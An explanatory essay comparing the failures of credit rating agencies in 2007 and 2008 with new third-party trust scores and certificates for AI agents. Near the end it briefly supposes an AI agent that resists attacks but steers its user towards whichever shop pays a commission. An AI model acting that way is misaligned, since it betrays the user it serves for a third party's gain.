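# Lessons from credit rating agency failures for third-party trust scores of AI agents

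## How credit ratings work and what happened to them in 2007 and 2008

A credit rating is a letter grade that a credit rating agency publishes as its opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The largest agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Companies and standards groups have recently begun to publish similar grades for AI agents. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that plans and uses tools to act, and it may send messages, change files or pay for things. An agent trust score is a number or letter, published by someone other than the user, that sums up how safe or reliable the agent is.

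Credit ratings have a track record of more than a century, while trust scores for AI agents have almost none. That record includes one enormous failure, when most of the top ratings on American mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 collapsed, but ratings on ordinary bonds performed decently for decades before and after. Both the failure and the decent performance help in judging whether grades for agents would inform or mislead the people who use them.

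### What the letters mean

A bond is a loan that many investors make together, in pieces they can resell. The issuer, such as a company, city or national government, pays interest and must repay the principal on a fixed date. An issuer that misses a payment is in default. A pension fund with two thousand bonds cannot study the accounts of every issuer, so it uses credit ratings.

S&P's scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C, with D for debts already in default. Pluses and minuses split most of the grades into finer steps. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. The top grade at either firm is called "triple-A". The lowest investment grade is BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's). Everything below that is speculative grade, or junk, which many investors are not allowed to hold.

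The definitions of credit ratings contain no default rates. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet the commitments on the debt, and uses progressively weaker wording for the lower grades. An AAA bond should default less often than an AA bond, and an AA bond less often than an A, but the agencies do not promise how often any of them will default in a given decade, which depends on the economy. A rating therefore ranks relative risk, and a recession in which defaults rise at every grade does not refute it. But if AAA debt of one kind turns out to be far riskier than AAA debt of another, that does count against the ratings, because the reader sees the same grade on both.

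Rating agencies grade particular debts as well as companies. S&P typically gives a company's junior debts a lower grade than its senior ones, because junior creditors are repaid after senior ones in a bankruptcy. The design of mortgage securities is based on this order of repayment.

### How the issuer came to pay

In 1909 John Moody, a New York publisher of financial manuals, gave letter grades to American railroad bonds and sold the grades to investors in a book. Poor's began rating bonds in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922, and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941 to form what is now S&P. For about sixty years after Moody's first book, the investors who used the ratings paid for them.

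Around 1970 the agencies moved to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a rated product pays for the rating. Accounts of the change usually give two reasons. Photocopiers had become common, so one subscriber could pass the grades on to a dozen people who had not paid for them. Also, an issuer that hires an agency shows its analysts forecasts, plans and other unpublished information, so the agency can base its grade on more than the public accounts. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 probably helped, since it made investors nervous and gave issuers a reason to reassure them. These were reasonable grounds for the change, but it made the firm that wants a high grade the customer, and researchers have since tried to measure how much this distorts the grades.

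The agencies acquired an official role in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, chose ratings as the measure of risk for deciding how much capital brokers should hold against their bonds. Under such a rule, a new agency could sell AAA ratings, the highest grade, to anyone who paid. The SEC therefore accepted ratings only from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), and gave that status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other rules and contracts later used the same category.

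### How ordinary mortgages became AAA securities

Repayment of an ordinary bond depends on one borrower. Structured finance pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches, which take losses in a set order.

A bank might assemble a $100 million pool of home loans and sell claims on it in three tranches: $80 million senior, $15 million middle and $5 million bottom. If borrowers default and the pool loses $4 million, the bottom tranche absorbs the whole loss. If the pool loses $20 million, the bottom and middle investors lose everything, but the senior investors are still repaid in full. To rate the senior tranche AAA, an agency has to believe that the pool will lose no more than a fifth of its value, not that the individual loans are safe.

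The figures are invented, and the senior layer is, if anything, smaller than in real deals. Before the crisis, rating agencies gave a triple-A to 80 to 95% of a typical deal whose loans were subprime (made to borrowers with weak credit histories) or Alt-A (made with little or no documentation).

The middle tranches could be hard to sell, so bankers repackaged them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). They bought BBB tranches from many mortgage securities, pooled them and cut the new pool into tranches. The agencies then rated the senior part of that pool AAA as well. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, described in its final report (2011) how CDOs created new demand for the lower-rated tranches and so transformed the mortgage market.

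```
Home loans
    |
    v
Mortgage security:  AAA | AA | A | BBB | first-loss
                                    |
                                    |  pooled with BBB tranches
                                    |  of many other deals
                                    v
CDO:                AAA | AA | A | BBB | first-loss

Losses start at the right and move left.
```

Suppose the BBB tranche of each mortgage security takes the losses between 5% and 8% of its pool, so that losses of 8% wipe it out. If this happens in a few of the deals a CDO holds, the CDO's bottom tranche covers the damage. If it happens in nearly all of them at once, the CDO has no assets left, and even its AAA investors lose their money. A CDO's AAA rating therefore depended on default correlation, the tendency of loans to fail together because they share a cause, and the agencies estimated it badly. The pools were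 also not very diverse. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that about 75% of the CDOs they studied consisted of mortgages from two years, 2005 and 2006.

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The three agencies' combined yearly revenue doubled from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. In a separate investigation, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced most of the increase to complex products.

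### The downgrades

American house prices peaked in 2006. By January 2007 borrowers had fallen behind on nearly 10% of subprime loans, up 68% in a year, and by late February 22 subprime lenders had closed. Moody's and S&P kept issuing AAA ratings through the first half of the year. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring, according to the Senate subcommittee's report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The subcommittee suspected that the agencies were rushing deals through while they still could, but it raised this only as a question and had no document to prove it.

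On July 10 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities with an original value of about $5.2 billion. The same day S&P warned that it might downgrade 612, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. The Commission's chairman, Angelides (2010), pointed out in *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* that house prices were then only about 4% below their peak. Neither agency gave the Senate investigators any meaningful record from the time explaining why it acted when it did. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told them he could not recall any part of the decision.

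CDO downgrades followed, because CDOs were pools made from the tranches that had just been downgraded. In October Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities with an original value of $10 billion. In December it downgraded another $14 billion and put $105 billion on watch. Over all of 2007, Moody's counted 8,725 downgrades and 1,954 upgrades in structured finance. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 subprime mortgage securities and more than 1,900 CDO securities. Investors had originally bought these securities for about $534 billion.

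The agencies downgraded some deals within months of rating them. Moody's and S&P gave AAA ratings to tranches of Delphinus CDO 2007-1, a $1.6 billion deal, in July and August 2007, when the mass downgrades had already begun. They started to downgrade the deal that same year, and by the end of 2008 its AAA tranches were junk. Both agencies also gave AAA ratings to three tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 in April 2007. Most of that deal's tranches were junk six months later, and the AAA securities became worthless in 2008.

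Accounts agree that the mass downgrades happened but disagree about how much of the wider crisis to blame on the rating agencies. The Senate subcommittee called the downgrades the immediate trigger, "perhaps more than any other single event". The downgrades forced investors who could no longer hold the securities to sell them, and new deals found no buyers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the collapse of the housing bubble first and listed the agencies among several causes, but it also concluded that the crisis "could not have happened" without them. Four of the Commission's ten members dissented from its report.

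### Which securities fell, and how far

People quote several percentages for the failure, often as if they measured the same thing. They do not.

In 2006, Moody's gave Aaa ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion. Angelides put the share that Moody's had downgraded by the middle of 2010 at 83%. This is the best-known figure, and it includes downgrades of any size, even a single step from Aaa to Aa1.

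A stricter measure is the share of securities that fell from AAA to junk, a drop of at least ten steps. The Senate subcommittee published a table of these shares, using data as of February 8, 2010 from BlackRock Solutions, part of the asset manager BlackRock. The columns show the year of the security, and the rows show the kind of loan in the pool.

| Loans in the pool | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
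|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime, fixed rate | 3% | 39% | 81% | 92% |
| Prime, adjustable rate | 9% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| Alt-A, fixed rate | 10% | 73% | 96% | 98% |
| Alt-A, adjustable rate | 17% | 81% | 98% | 96% |
| Option ARM | 50% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Subprime | 11% | 53% | 93% | 91% |

(An option ARM is an adjustable-rate loan on which the borrower may pay so little each month that the debt grows.)

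The year a mortgage security was issued mattered more than the type of loan behind it. AAA securities backed by fixed-rate loans to prime borrowers, the most creditworthy customers, almost always kept their investment grade if they were issued in 2004, but 92% of those issued in 2007 lost it. Subprime securities did not have the highest rate of such downgrades.

The table seems inconsistent with the 83% figure. Securities downgraded to junk are a subset of all downgraded securities, so the junk share of any group should be no larger than its downgraded share, but five of the table's six junk figures for 2006 are above 83%. The two sources must have covered different securities or weighted them differently. For example, BlackRock may have left out securities that borrowers had already paid off, but the table comes with no description of its method. It is safer to quote each figure with its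 own description than to combine them into "about 90%".

The subcommittee's notes also report that by February 2008 Moody's had downgraded at least one tranche in 94.2% of the subprime deals it rated in 2006. A deal counts even if only its lowest tranche was downgraded, so this figure is little evidence of how the AAA tranches performed. The notes cite S&P's report that it had downgraded 44.3% of the subprime tranches, across all grades, that it rated between early 2005 and the third quarter of 2007.

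These figures concern securities that private banks put together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that the mortgage securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, essentially held their value through the crisis.

A downgrade is also only a change of opinion, and some AAA securities that were downgraded to junk kept paying. Defaults are stricter evidence, but they come later. According to S&P figures in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had originally rated AAA, and 1.09% of those it had rated BBB, had defaulted by September 15, 2007. These rates made the ratings look excellent, even though the mass downgrades had started two months earlier. Most of the securities were new and had been issued while house prices were rising, so their ratings had not yet been tested under the conditions they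 were supposed to withstand.

### What the SEC's examiners found

SEC staff had meanwhile examined how the agencies produced their ratings, and a summary the SEC published in July 2008 reported shortcomings at every firm examined. None had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, according to a passage reproduced on the law blog Corporate Law and Governance (2008). The firms did not always disclose, or even document, significant parts of the rating process. The number of deals had grown since 2002, but at two agencies the number of staff rating CDOs had not kept pace, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. Internal documents showed that two agencies issued ratings on some products while questions raised in the analysis were still unresolved.

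The SEC had more criticisms of Moody's, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It faulted the firm for keeping no documentation of how it had rated most deals, for letting conflicts of interest affect rating decisions, and for not verifying the mortgage data behind its ratings, a job Moody's left to due diligence firms and others. The Commission itself concluded that the agencies "abysmally failed in their central mission".

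Poor documentation makes it hard for anyone, including the agency, to find out later why a rating was wrong, though it does not prove that the rating was wrong.

### The record on corporate bonds

The same firms, with the same letters and the same issuer-pays arrangement, were also grading companies, and there the record is much better.

Of the companies that S&P rated AAA between 1981 and 2024, 0.34% defaulted within five years. For AAA structured finance between 1976 and 2024, the rate was 3.49%, about ten times as high. Both figures come from S&P Global, which has no motive to overstate the second. The structured finance average also includes decades of products unrelated to the mortgage boom, so it understates how badly the 2006 and 2007 securities performed.

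Corporate default rates continue to rise further down the rating scale. In S&P's long-run averages, fewer than one company in fifty defaults within five years of a BBB rating, roughly one in fifteen after a BB, one in six after a B, and nearly half after a CCC or lower. AAA-rated structured finance securities performed worse than BBB-rated companies.

Recent years look similar. In 2024, 130 companies that had an S&P rating at the start of the year defaulted, and 97 of them had begun the year at CCC or C, the bottom of the scale, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025). S&P Global Ratings reported a share of 78% for the year before. These one-year figures are an easier test than the five-year rates, because an agency can lower a company's grade as its troubles become public, which has usually happened by the January before a default.

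Corporate ratings have also missed impending bankruptcies. Enron kept an investment-grade rating until days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and Lehman Brothers still had a rating in the A range on the day it failed in 2008. The corporate AAA figure also rests on a small number of companies, because the agencies rarely give that grade. *Remarks by Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2011) compares the six American corporations that had a AAA rating at the beginning of 2010 with the nearly 45,000 mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA from 2000 to 2007.

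McDaniel used this contrast when he told the Commission in June 2010 that the poor performance of the housing-related ratings had "not at all been replicated elsewhere". That is roughly right for corporate bonds but too generous for structured finance. The news site Truthout reported in *Moody's Bungled Ratings on Community Bank Bonds, Too* that between 2000 and 2008 Moody's rated at least 103 CDOs, valued at $55 billion, that held the debt of banks, insurers and real estate investment trusts, and that many of these later became virtually worthless. These CDOs contained no home loans, but bankers had built them in the same way as housing-related securities, by pooling the debts of similar borrowers and cutting the pool into tranches.

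## The trust scores for AI agents now on offer

Nearly all the schemes for grading AI agents date from 2025 or 2026, and some are still only plans. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, had most of a century of bond defaults to learn from before the mortgage boom. The bodies that issue agent trust scores, or graders, mostly get their evidence in one of two ways. Some test a system before anyone relies on it, and so work much like a credit rating agency. Others watch what an agent does in real transactions, and so work more like a credit bureau, which collects people's payment records and supplies credit scores to lenders.

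### Grades from tests

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, launched RiskRubric in September 2025. The first version graded AI models, not agents. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) described grades from A to F for more than 40 models, updated monthly. Each model was tested with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts, which try to trick it into misbehaving. Reviewers also checked its developer's published documentation. Anyone could read the main grades for free, and Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) presented the first version as a public leaderboard.

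RiskRubric combines six sub-scores, called pillars, into a number from 0 to 100, which it converts to a letter grade. In June 2026, the Alliance announced a second version with different pillars and weights. Its chief technology officer gave both sets of weights in a blog post, *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026).

| Pillar | What it covers | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training disclosures, licence terms | 15% | 16% |
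| Reliability | How much the answers vary when testers repeat a prompt | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Resistance to prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data, leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement over time | 5% | none |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its scope | none | 16% |

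(A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as a web page. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its own rules.)

Catteddu dropped Reputation because it mixed up the model's behaviour with the track record of its vendor, the company that makes or sells it. That complaint is fair, but Reputation was also the only pillar that drew on history, and without it a grade rests only on tests and documents. The new weights are nearly equal, and Catteddu offers no data to support either the old or the new weights. The Alliance also plans to adjust the scoring to the type of system.

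Version 2 would extend the grades to agents and to MCP servers, which are programs that offer outside tools to AI models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Testers would judge agents on whole tasks, whereas they judge models on their responses to prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the scores on how much harm an attack could do, how likely it is, and how often it succeeds in testing.

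The first version relied on a single testing program, or scanner. In version 2, outside firms would run their own scanners under the Alliance's rules, which include a requirement to keep the raw test results. The first three firms are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. Each score would carry a confidence index based on how many different scanners contributed to it. This information is useful, but it is a poor measure of whether the grade is right, because the scanners may all miss the same weakness. Similarly, Moody's and S&P both rated Delphinus CDO 2007-1 AAA.

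The Alliance planned to launch version 2 in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. On November 19, seven weeks after the quarter ended, Catteddu's post still had the sentence "The new platform will launch in Q3 2026", and there seems to be no launch notice.

It is even less clear whether RiskRubric grades agents yet. Catteddu includes agents in version 2, but the Cloud Security Alliance's press release from the same day, *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), lists only MCP servers as new coverage. *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use*, from PointGuard AI, one of the scanner firms, describes the firm's work for the Alliance as rating models and MCP servers. In August the CSAI Foundation (2026), the Alliance's AI arm, labelled RiskRubric "Model & agent trust scanning" in a list of its work.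 That label is weak evidence that anyone has graded an agent, so it is safer to treat RiskRubric as a set of model grades with agent grades to come.

Readers pay nothing for the main grades. The foundation says that the technology companies Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving underwrite its work. The Alliance did not say in its June announcements who would pay the scanner firms. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the concept paper for version 2, so one of the firms that will apply the method also helped to write it.

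The security company Adversa AI rates actual agents. Its *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 of them by security risk, and the company has released the scoring framework as open source. Adversa calls the rating independent, but it also sells attack testing and live protection to businesses that build and run agents (Adversa AI, *Top MCP security resources*, 2026). The ranking therefore also advertises those services, and a vendor with a poor rank is a possible customer. The ranks may still be accurate, but buyers should know about this commercial interest.

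### A certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. A vendor whose agent meets the standard receives a certificate. Certification is pass or fail, so it is not strictly a trust score, but a buyer who cannot inspect the agent would use it for the same purpose.

At the launch, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC writes the standard, tests agents against it, and offers liability cover to vendors and their customers in case an agent fails. The standard has 51 requirements on subjects from privacy to reliability, according to *axigetik*, an AWS Marketplace listing for a service that helps companies prepare for it. Auditors review a company's controls once a year, and the agent is tested at least quarterly.

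Outside auditing firms do part of the work for AIUC-1 certification. Schellman was the first that AIUC authorised. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says an auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then respond to thousands of adversarial prompts. RiskRubric's first version had no such access and relied on public material and the model's responses. The company seeking the AIUC-1 certificate is the auditor's client, which makes this a form of issuer-pays. Credit rating agencies similarly got their inside view of issuers by working for them.

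ElevenLabs, whose technology powers more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales and similar work, already holds an AIUC-1 certificate. The company credited the certificate with allowing "leading insurers" to write AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives the company a reason to certify agents honestly, because it would lose money if it certified an agent that should have failed. One founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that "insurance & standards go hand-in-hand". The argument is good to the extent that AIUC itself bears the losses, but AIUC has less at stake in each certificate if other insurers bear most of them. The ElevenLabs announcement credits more than one insurer but doesn't give their shares of the losses.

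These three schemes are less separate than a buyer comparing their results might assume. Sensiba lists the Cloud Security Alliance among the organisations that helped develop AIUC-1, and Adversa contributes to the Alliance's work.

### Scores from transactions

In April 2026, Experian, one of the large credit bureaus, announced Agent Trust, a service for AI agents that shop. In Experian's (2026) example, a consumer asks an agent to find noise-cancelling headphones. The agent compares products, recommends a pair and prepares the order, and the consumer approves it. Experian then confirms that the agent is acting for a verified person and issues a digital token as evidence of that person's identity, along with an estimate of the fraud risk.

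The trust score is a separate part of the service. Experian keeps a registry of agents and updates each one's score from its behaviour and other risk signals. The product page, *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, advertises the registry to businesses as a way to approve known good agents and to challenge or block those they cannot verify. These businesses are the customers, and they read the scores. The launch statement described the service as still in development with Visa, Cloudflare and Skyfire, and the product page now invites companies to get in touch. Neither gives a price or the number of agents scored.

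According to RegTech Analyst's *Can AI agents be trusted?*, the registry scores "human-bonded" agents, meaning agents that Experian has tied to a verified person. If so, each score applies to one person's agent rather than to the product. Two people who use the same shopping agent could have different scores, and a low score might reflect the user as much as the software. This may suit merchants well, since they mostly want to know whether the order is genuine and the payment won't be reversed, but it does little to help consumers choose a shopping agent.

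Ant International, the payments company that runs Alipay+, has a similar product called the Agent Trust Rating. It is part of the Agentic Mobile Protocol, which Ant introduced in April 2026 to let agents make payments through mobile wallets. Ant's release, which Treasury Today reprinted, describes the rating as a proprietary tool that "determines whether an agent is trustworthy" and controls how much autonomy the agent gets. Ant also gives payment partners a money-back guarantee if someone takes over an account, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*. Ant therefore issues the rating, is its main user, and presumably bears part of the cost when it is wrong. It is unclear how widely Ant has used the rating so far.

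In September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a common way to recognise agents across their networks. Under the plan that Ant International (2026) announced, each network keeps its own verification and decisions, so there would be no shared score. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, noted that the plan had no specifications, governance or timeline yet.

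### Public feedback, a draft format and a planned rating service

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that no single company controls. It sets up three registries, which are already in use. The first gives each agent an identity, the second stores feedback from people and programs that have dealt with it, and the third records the results of checks on its work. Anyone can read the feedback, but there is no official overall score, so each application that uses the registries has its own rules for whose feedback to count and how to combine it. Fake feedback is an obvious danger because posting costs only a transaction fee.

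AGTP-TRUST is a proposed format in which many graders could issue scores. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes it as an early working draft with placeholders in several places. The latest version, dated October 30, 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can file with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

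In Hood's format, a score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent with no history should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Every score includes the time it was calculated and its issuer's digital signature, so the receiver can detect a forged or outdated score. Hood recommends that receivers accept a score up to 24 hours old if the agent will only read information, but no more than 30 seconds old if it will buy something. By comparison, a bond rating can stay unchanged for years.

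The draft keeps the score separate from a "trust tier", which records how strong the proof of the agent's identity is. A top-tier agent that has behaved badly can score 0.30, while an agent with weaker proof of identity can score 0.85.

Hood leaves the formula to each issuer. A made-up example in the draft gives an agent 0.95 for provenance (where it comes from), 0.80 for attestation (technical proof of what software is running), 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance with policy, with no value for its reputation among other agents. The overall score is 0.78, but the plain average of the four numbers is 0.825, so the example combines them in some other way, which it does not explain. Hood recommends that issuers publish a description of their method, but also calls the calculation their intellectual property and what sets them apart from competitors. Two issuers could give the same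 agent quite different scores and both comply with the draft. Another draft on the IETF site, about trust in agents that make payments, has its own sections on scoring dimensions, weights and trust levels.

Stanford's Loyal Agents project, a collaboration with the American product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, is at an earlier stage. It aims to develop an open, neutral rating service that would tell users how well an agent performs and how far it meets legal duties such as care and loyalty. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a method in which a second AI model would act as a judge and look for risks in the agent's interactions, first in simulations and then in real settings. On its page, the lab lists goals but no ratings, and doesn't say who would pay for the service. Loyalty to the user is different from security, because an agent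 could resist every attack and still steer its user towards whichever shop pays a commission.

### Credit bureaus and credit rating agencies

The firms in Hood's section "The Credit Rating Pattern" are Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. These are credit bureaus, and their business differs from that of rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P in ways that matter for AI agents.

Lenders are the main buyers of a credit bureau's reports and scores. A lender that relies on inaccurate scores loses money on its loans, so it has reason to complain or try another bureau. Under the issuer-pays model, a credit rating agency is instead accountable to the seller of the debt, which pays for the rating.

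Bureaus also find out quickly whether their scores work. A typical American credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a payment within the next two years or so. Bureaus hold files on more than 200 million Americans, and lenders update them about once a month, so anyone with the data can check whether people with high scores miss fewer payments. A credit rating agency has far fewer failures to learn from, even when it rates companies, and for the mortgage securities of 2006 it had almost none until it was too late.

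Credit bureaus and rating agencies also differ in what the subject of a score can do about a mistake. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to see and dispute what is in their file, and the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so. An issuer can appeal to a rating agency, though largely under the agency's own procedures, and is unlikely to appeal a grade that is too high. The investors who would be harmed by an inflated grade have no comparable way to challenge it.

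AGTP-TRUST fits the bureau pattern well on evidence, since Hood wants scores to be based on logged behaviour, but less well in other respects. A lender chooses which bureau to ask, whereas Hood's draft puts the score in an identity document signed by the body that registered the agent, so the agent's owner seems to make the initial choice of grader. The receiver can protect itself by ignoring graders it does not recognise. Hood does not settle who pays the graders. Hood also lists dispute processes among the things that existing bureaus could bring to agent scoring, but no section of the draft sets one up.

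The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Evidence | Who pays | Who reads it | Status | Nearest relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskRubric | Tests and documents | Sponsors; scanner funding unclear | Companies choosing AI systems | Models live, agents unconfirmed | Credit rating agency, without issuer-pays |
| AIRQ | Security assessment | Apparently Adversa | Companies choosing or running agents | Published | Credit rating agency, without issuer-pays |
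| AIUC-1 | Code, logs and attack tests | Vendor | Business buyers and insurers | Live | Credit rating agency, with issuer-pays |
| Experian Agent Trust | Identity and behaviour | Merchants and payment firms | The same firms | On offer | Credit bureau |
| Ant's Agent Trust Rating | Proprietary | Apparently Ant | Ant's own network | Announced, use unclear | A lender's in-house score |
| ERC-8004 | Feedback from users | Whoever posts it | Anyone | Live | Customer reviews |
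| AGTP-TRUST | Up to the issuer, ideally logged behaviour | Open | Systems that deal with the agent | Draft | Credit bureau, in intention |
| Loyal Agents | Judgements by an AI model | Not stated | Users of agents | Planned | Consumer product testing |

AIUC-1 is the closest match to a credit rating agency after 1970, but it has an advantage because insurance claims could in time provide the record of failures that the agencies lacked for mortgage securities. Fortune reported that AIUC planned from the start to track where agents go wrong, but it is unclear whether AIUC will publish that record.

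Like the credit rating agencies, RiskRubric and AIRQ offer expert opinions on a fairly small number of subjects. There is no steady supply of results to compare those opinions with, so for now readers have to rely on the tests behind a grade. To check an A, someone would need to know how often A-rated systems cause harm in use compared with C-rated ones. The Alliance's AI Risk Observatory, which now includes RiskRubric, aims to show the industry how agents fail, so it might one day supply those figures.

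Experian's agent scores should be much easier to check, because fraud reports and disputed charges arrive within weeks or months of a purchase. Its customers are also the firms that lose money when a score is wrong. The product page promises an auditable record for disputes about purchases, but it offers no procedure for an agent's owner to contest the agent's score. It is also unclear whether the law on credit reports would cover a score that belongs to an agent but is tied to a named consumer.

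Even here the comparison with a person's credit history is imperfect, because a vendor can replace an agent's base model, the AI model it is built on, in an afternoon. The agent's good record would then describe software that is no longer running, whereas someone who has paid their bills for ten years is still the same person next month.

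## Three views on whether agent grades would help

People disagree about whether a published grade helps those who read it. Some economists and AI governance researchers think buyers need grades because they cannot see quality themselves. Frank Partnoy, a law professor who has criticised credit rating agencies since 1999, thinks a market can depend on ratings that carry almost no information. Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, would accept certificates and scores for AI products under certain conditions. There is hardly any data yet on how agent grades perform, so all of them argue mostly from theory and older markets.

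### Lemons, and a worked example

The best-known argument for grades comes from a paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). The owner of a car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad one), but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

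In Akerlof's model, this ends with no market. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only people whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys.

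The same argument applies to AI agents. Suppose half of all agents are safe and half are unsafe. A safe agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its vendor 70 to make. An unsafe one is worth 20 and costs almost nothing to make. Without a grade, buyers offer the average value, 60. Vendors of safe agents cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise this, they offer only 20.

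Now a grader tests the agents and gives an A to 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Out of every 100 agents, 45 safe and 5 unsafe ones get an A, so an agent with an A is worth (45 × 100 + 5 × 20) / 50 = 92 on average. A safe vendor with an A makes a profit of 22 and stays, so the grade keeps most safe vendors in the market even though the grader makes mistakes in both directions.

The value of an A falls as the grader lets more unsafe agents through:

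| Unsafe agents that get an A | Average worth of an agent with an A | Safe vendor's profit at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 22 |
| 30% | 80 | 10 |
| 50% | about 71 | about 1 |
| 60% | 68 | −2, so it leaves |

The break-even point is 54% if a safe vendor spends the 70 only after getting its A. A vendor that must spend the money first also faces a 10% chance that its safe agent won't get an A, so it would give up at about 43%.

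The table also assumes that buyers know how lenient the grader is. Buyers overpay by about 21 on every purchase if half of the unsafe agents get an A and they still believe that an A is worth 92. All the vendors with an A gain from this mistake, including the safe ones, so none of them has much reason to point it out.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the ways that markets deal with hidden quality. He cautioned that certifiers have to be credible, because even able students suffer when employers do not trust their school. He also warned that the institutions that vouch for quality tend to be large, so "concentrations of power" can develop. Moody's and S&P are examples.

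### The case that grades inform

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper, applies Akerlof's argument to AI companies. If one company pays for safety teams, ethics boards and staged attacks on its own system, a competitor can skip that work and use the same marketing language. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they discount both, and the careful company gets little return on its spending.

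Investors have the same trouble, according to a survey the paper cites of 56 people who work in venture capital. 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and what investors say may differ from what they fund.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that voluntary disclosure of how AI systems behave, the obvious alternative to grades, penalises honest companies. A company that documents a weakness gives material to regulators, competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, a risk it could avoid by publishing nothing. Nobody checks voluntary disclosures either. The paper therefore calls for an independent body to verify how AI systems perform in use and publish comparable results in tiers. The higher tiers would require evidence that a system benefits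 the people it affects, which goes further than RiskRubric or AIUC-1.

The paper compares ten existing standards, laws and tools and finds that only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label, is a strong signal to the market. The comparison leaves out the schemes for grading agents, so the finding may already be out of date for them.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) makes a similar argument about agents that hire other agents. A registry entry lists an agent's skills but not how often it performs them correctly, and errors build up along a chain. If three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time. In Mittal's model, honest advertising is more profitable once keeping up a false claim costs more than it brings in, and independent tests can create that cost.

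Mittal also addresses an objection to every grader, that the buyer now has to trust the tester instead of the vendor. Mittal's main answer is that testers should publish signed records that others can re-run, which works for a public benchmark. But Mittal concedes that some abilities are too expensive to retest, and that for these "the trust problem genuinely returns". The ability to behave carefully over a long and varied task is probably one of them.

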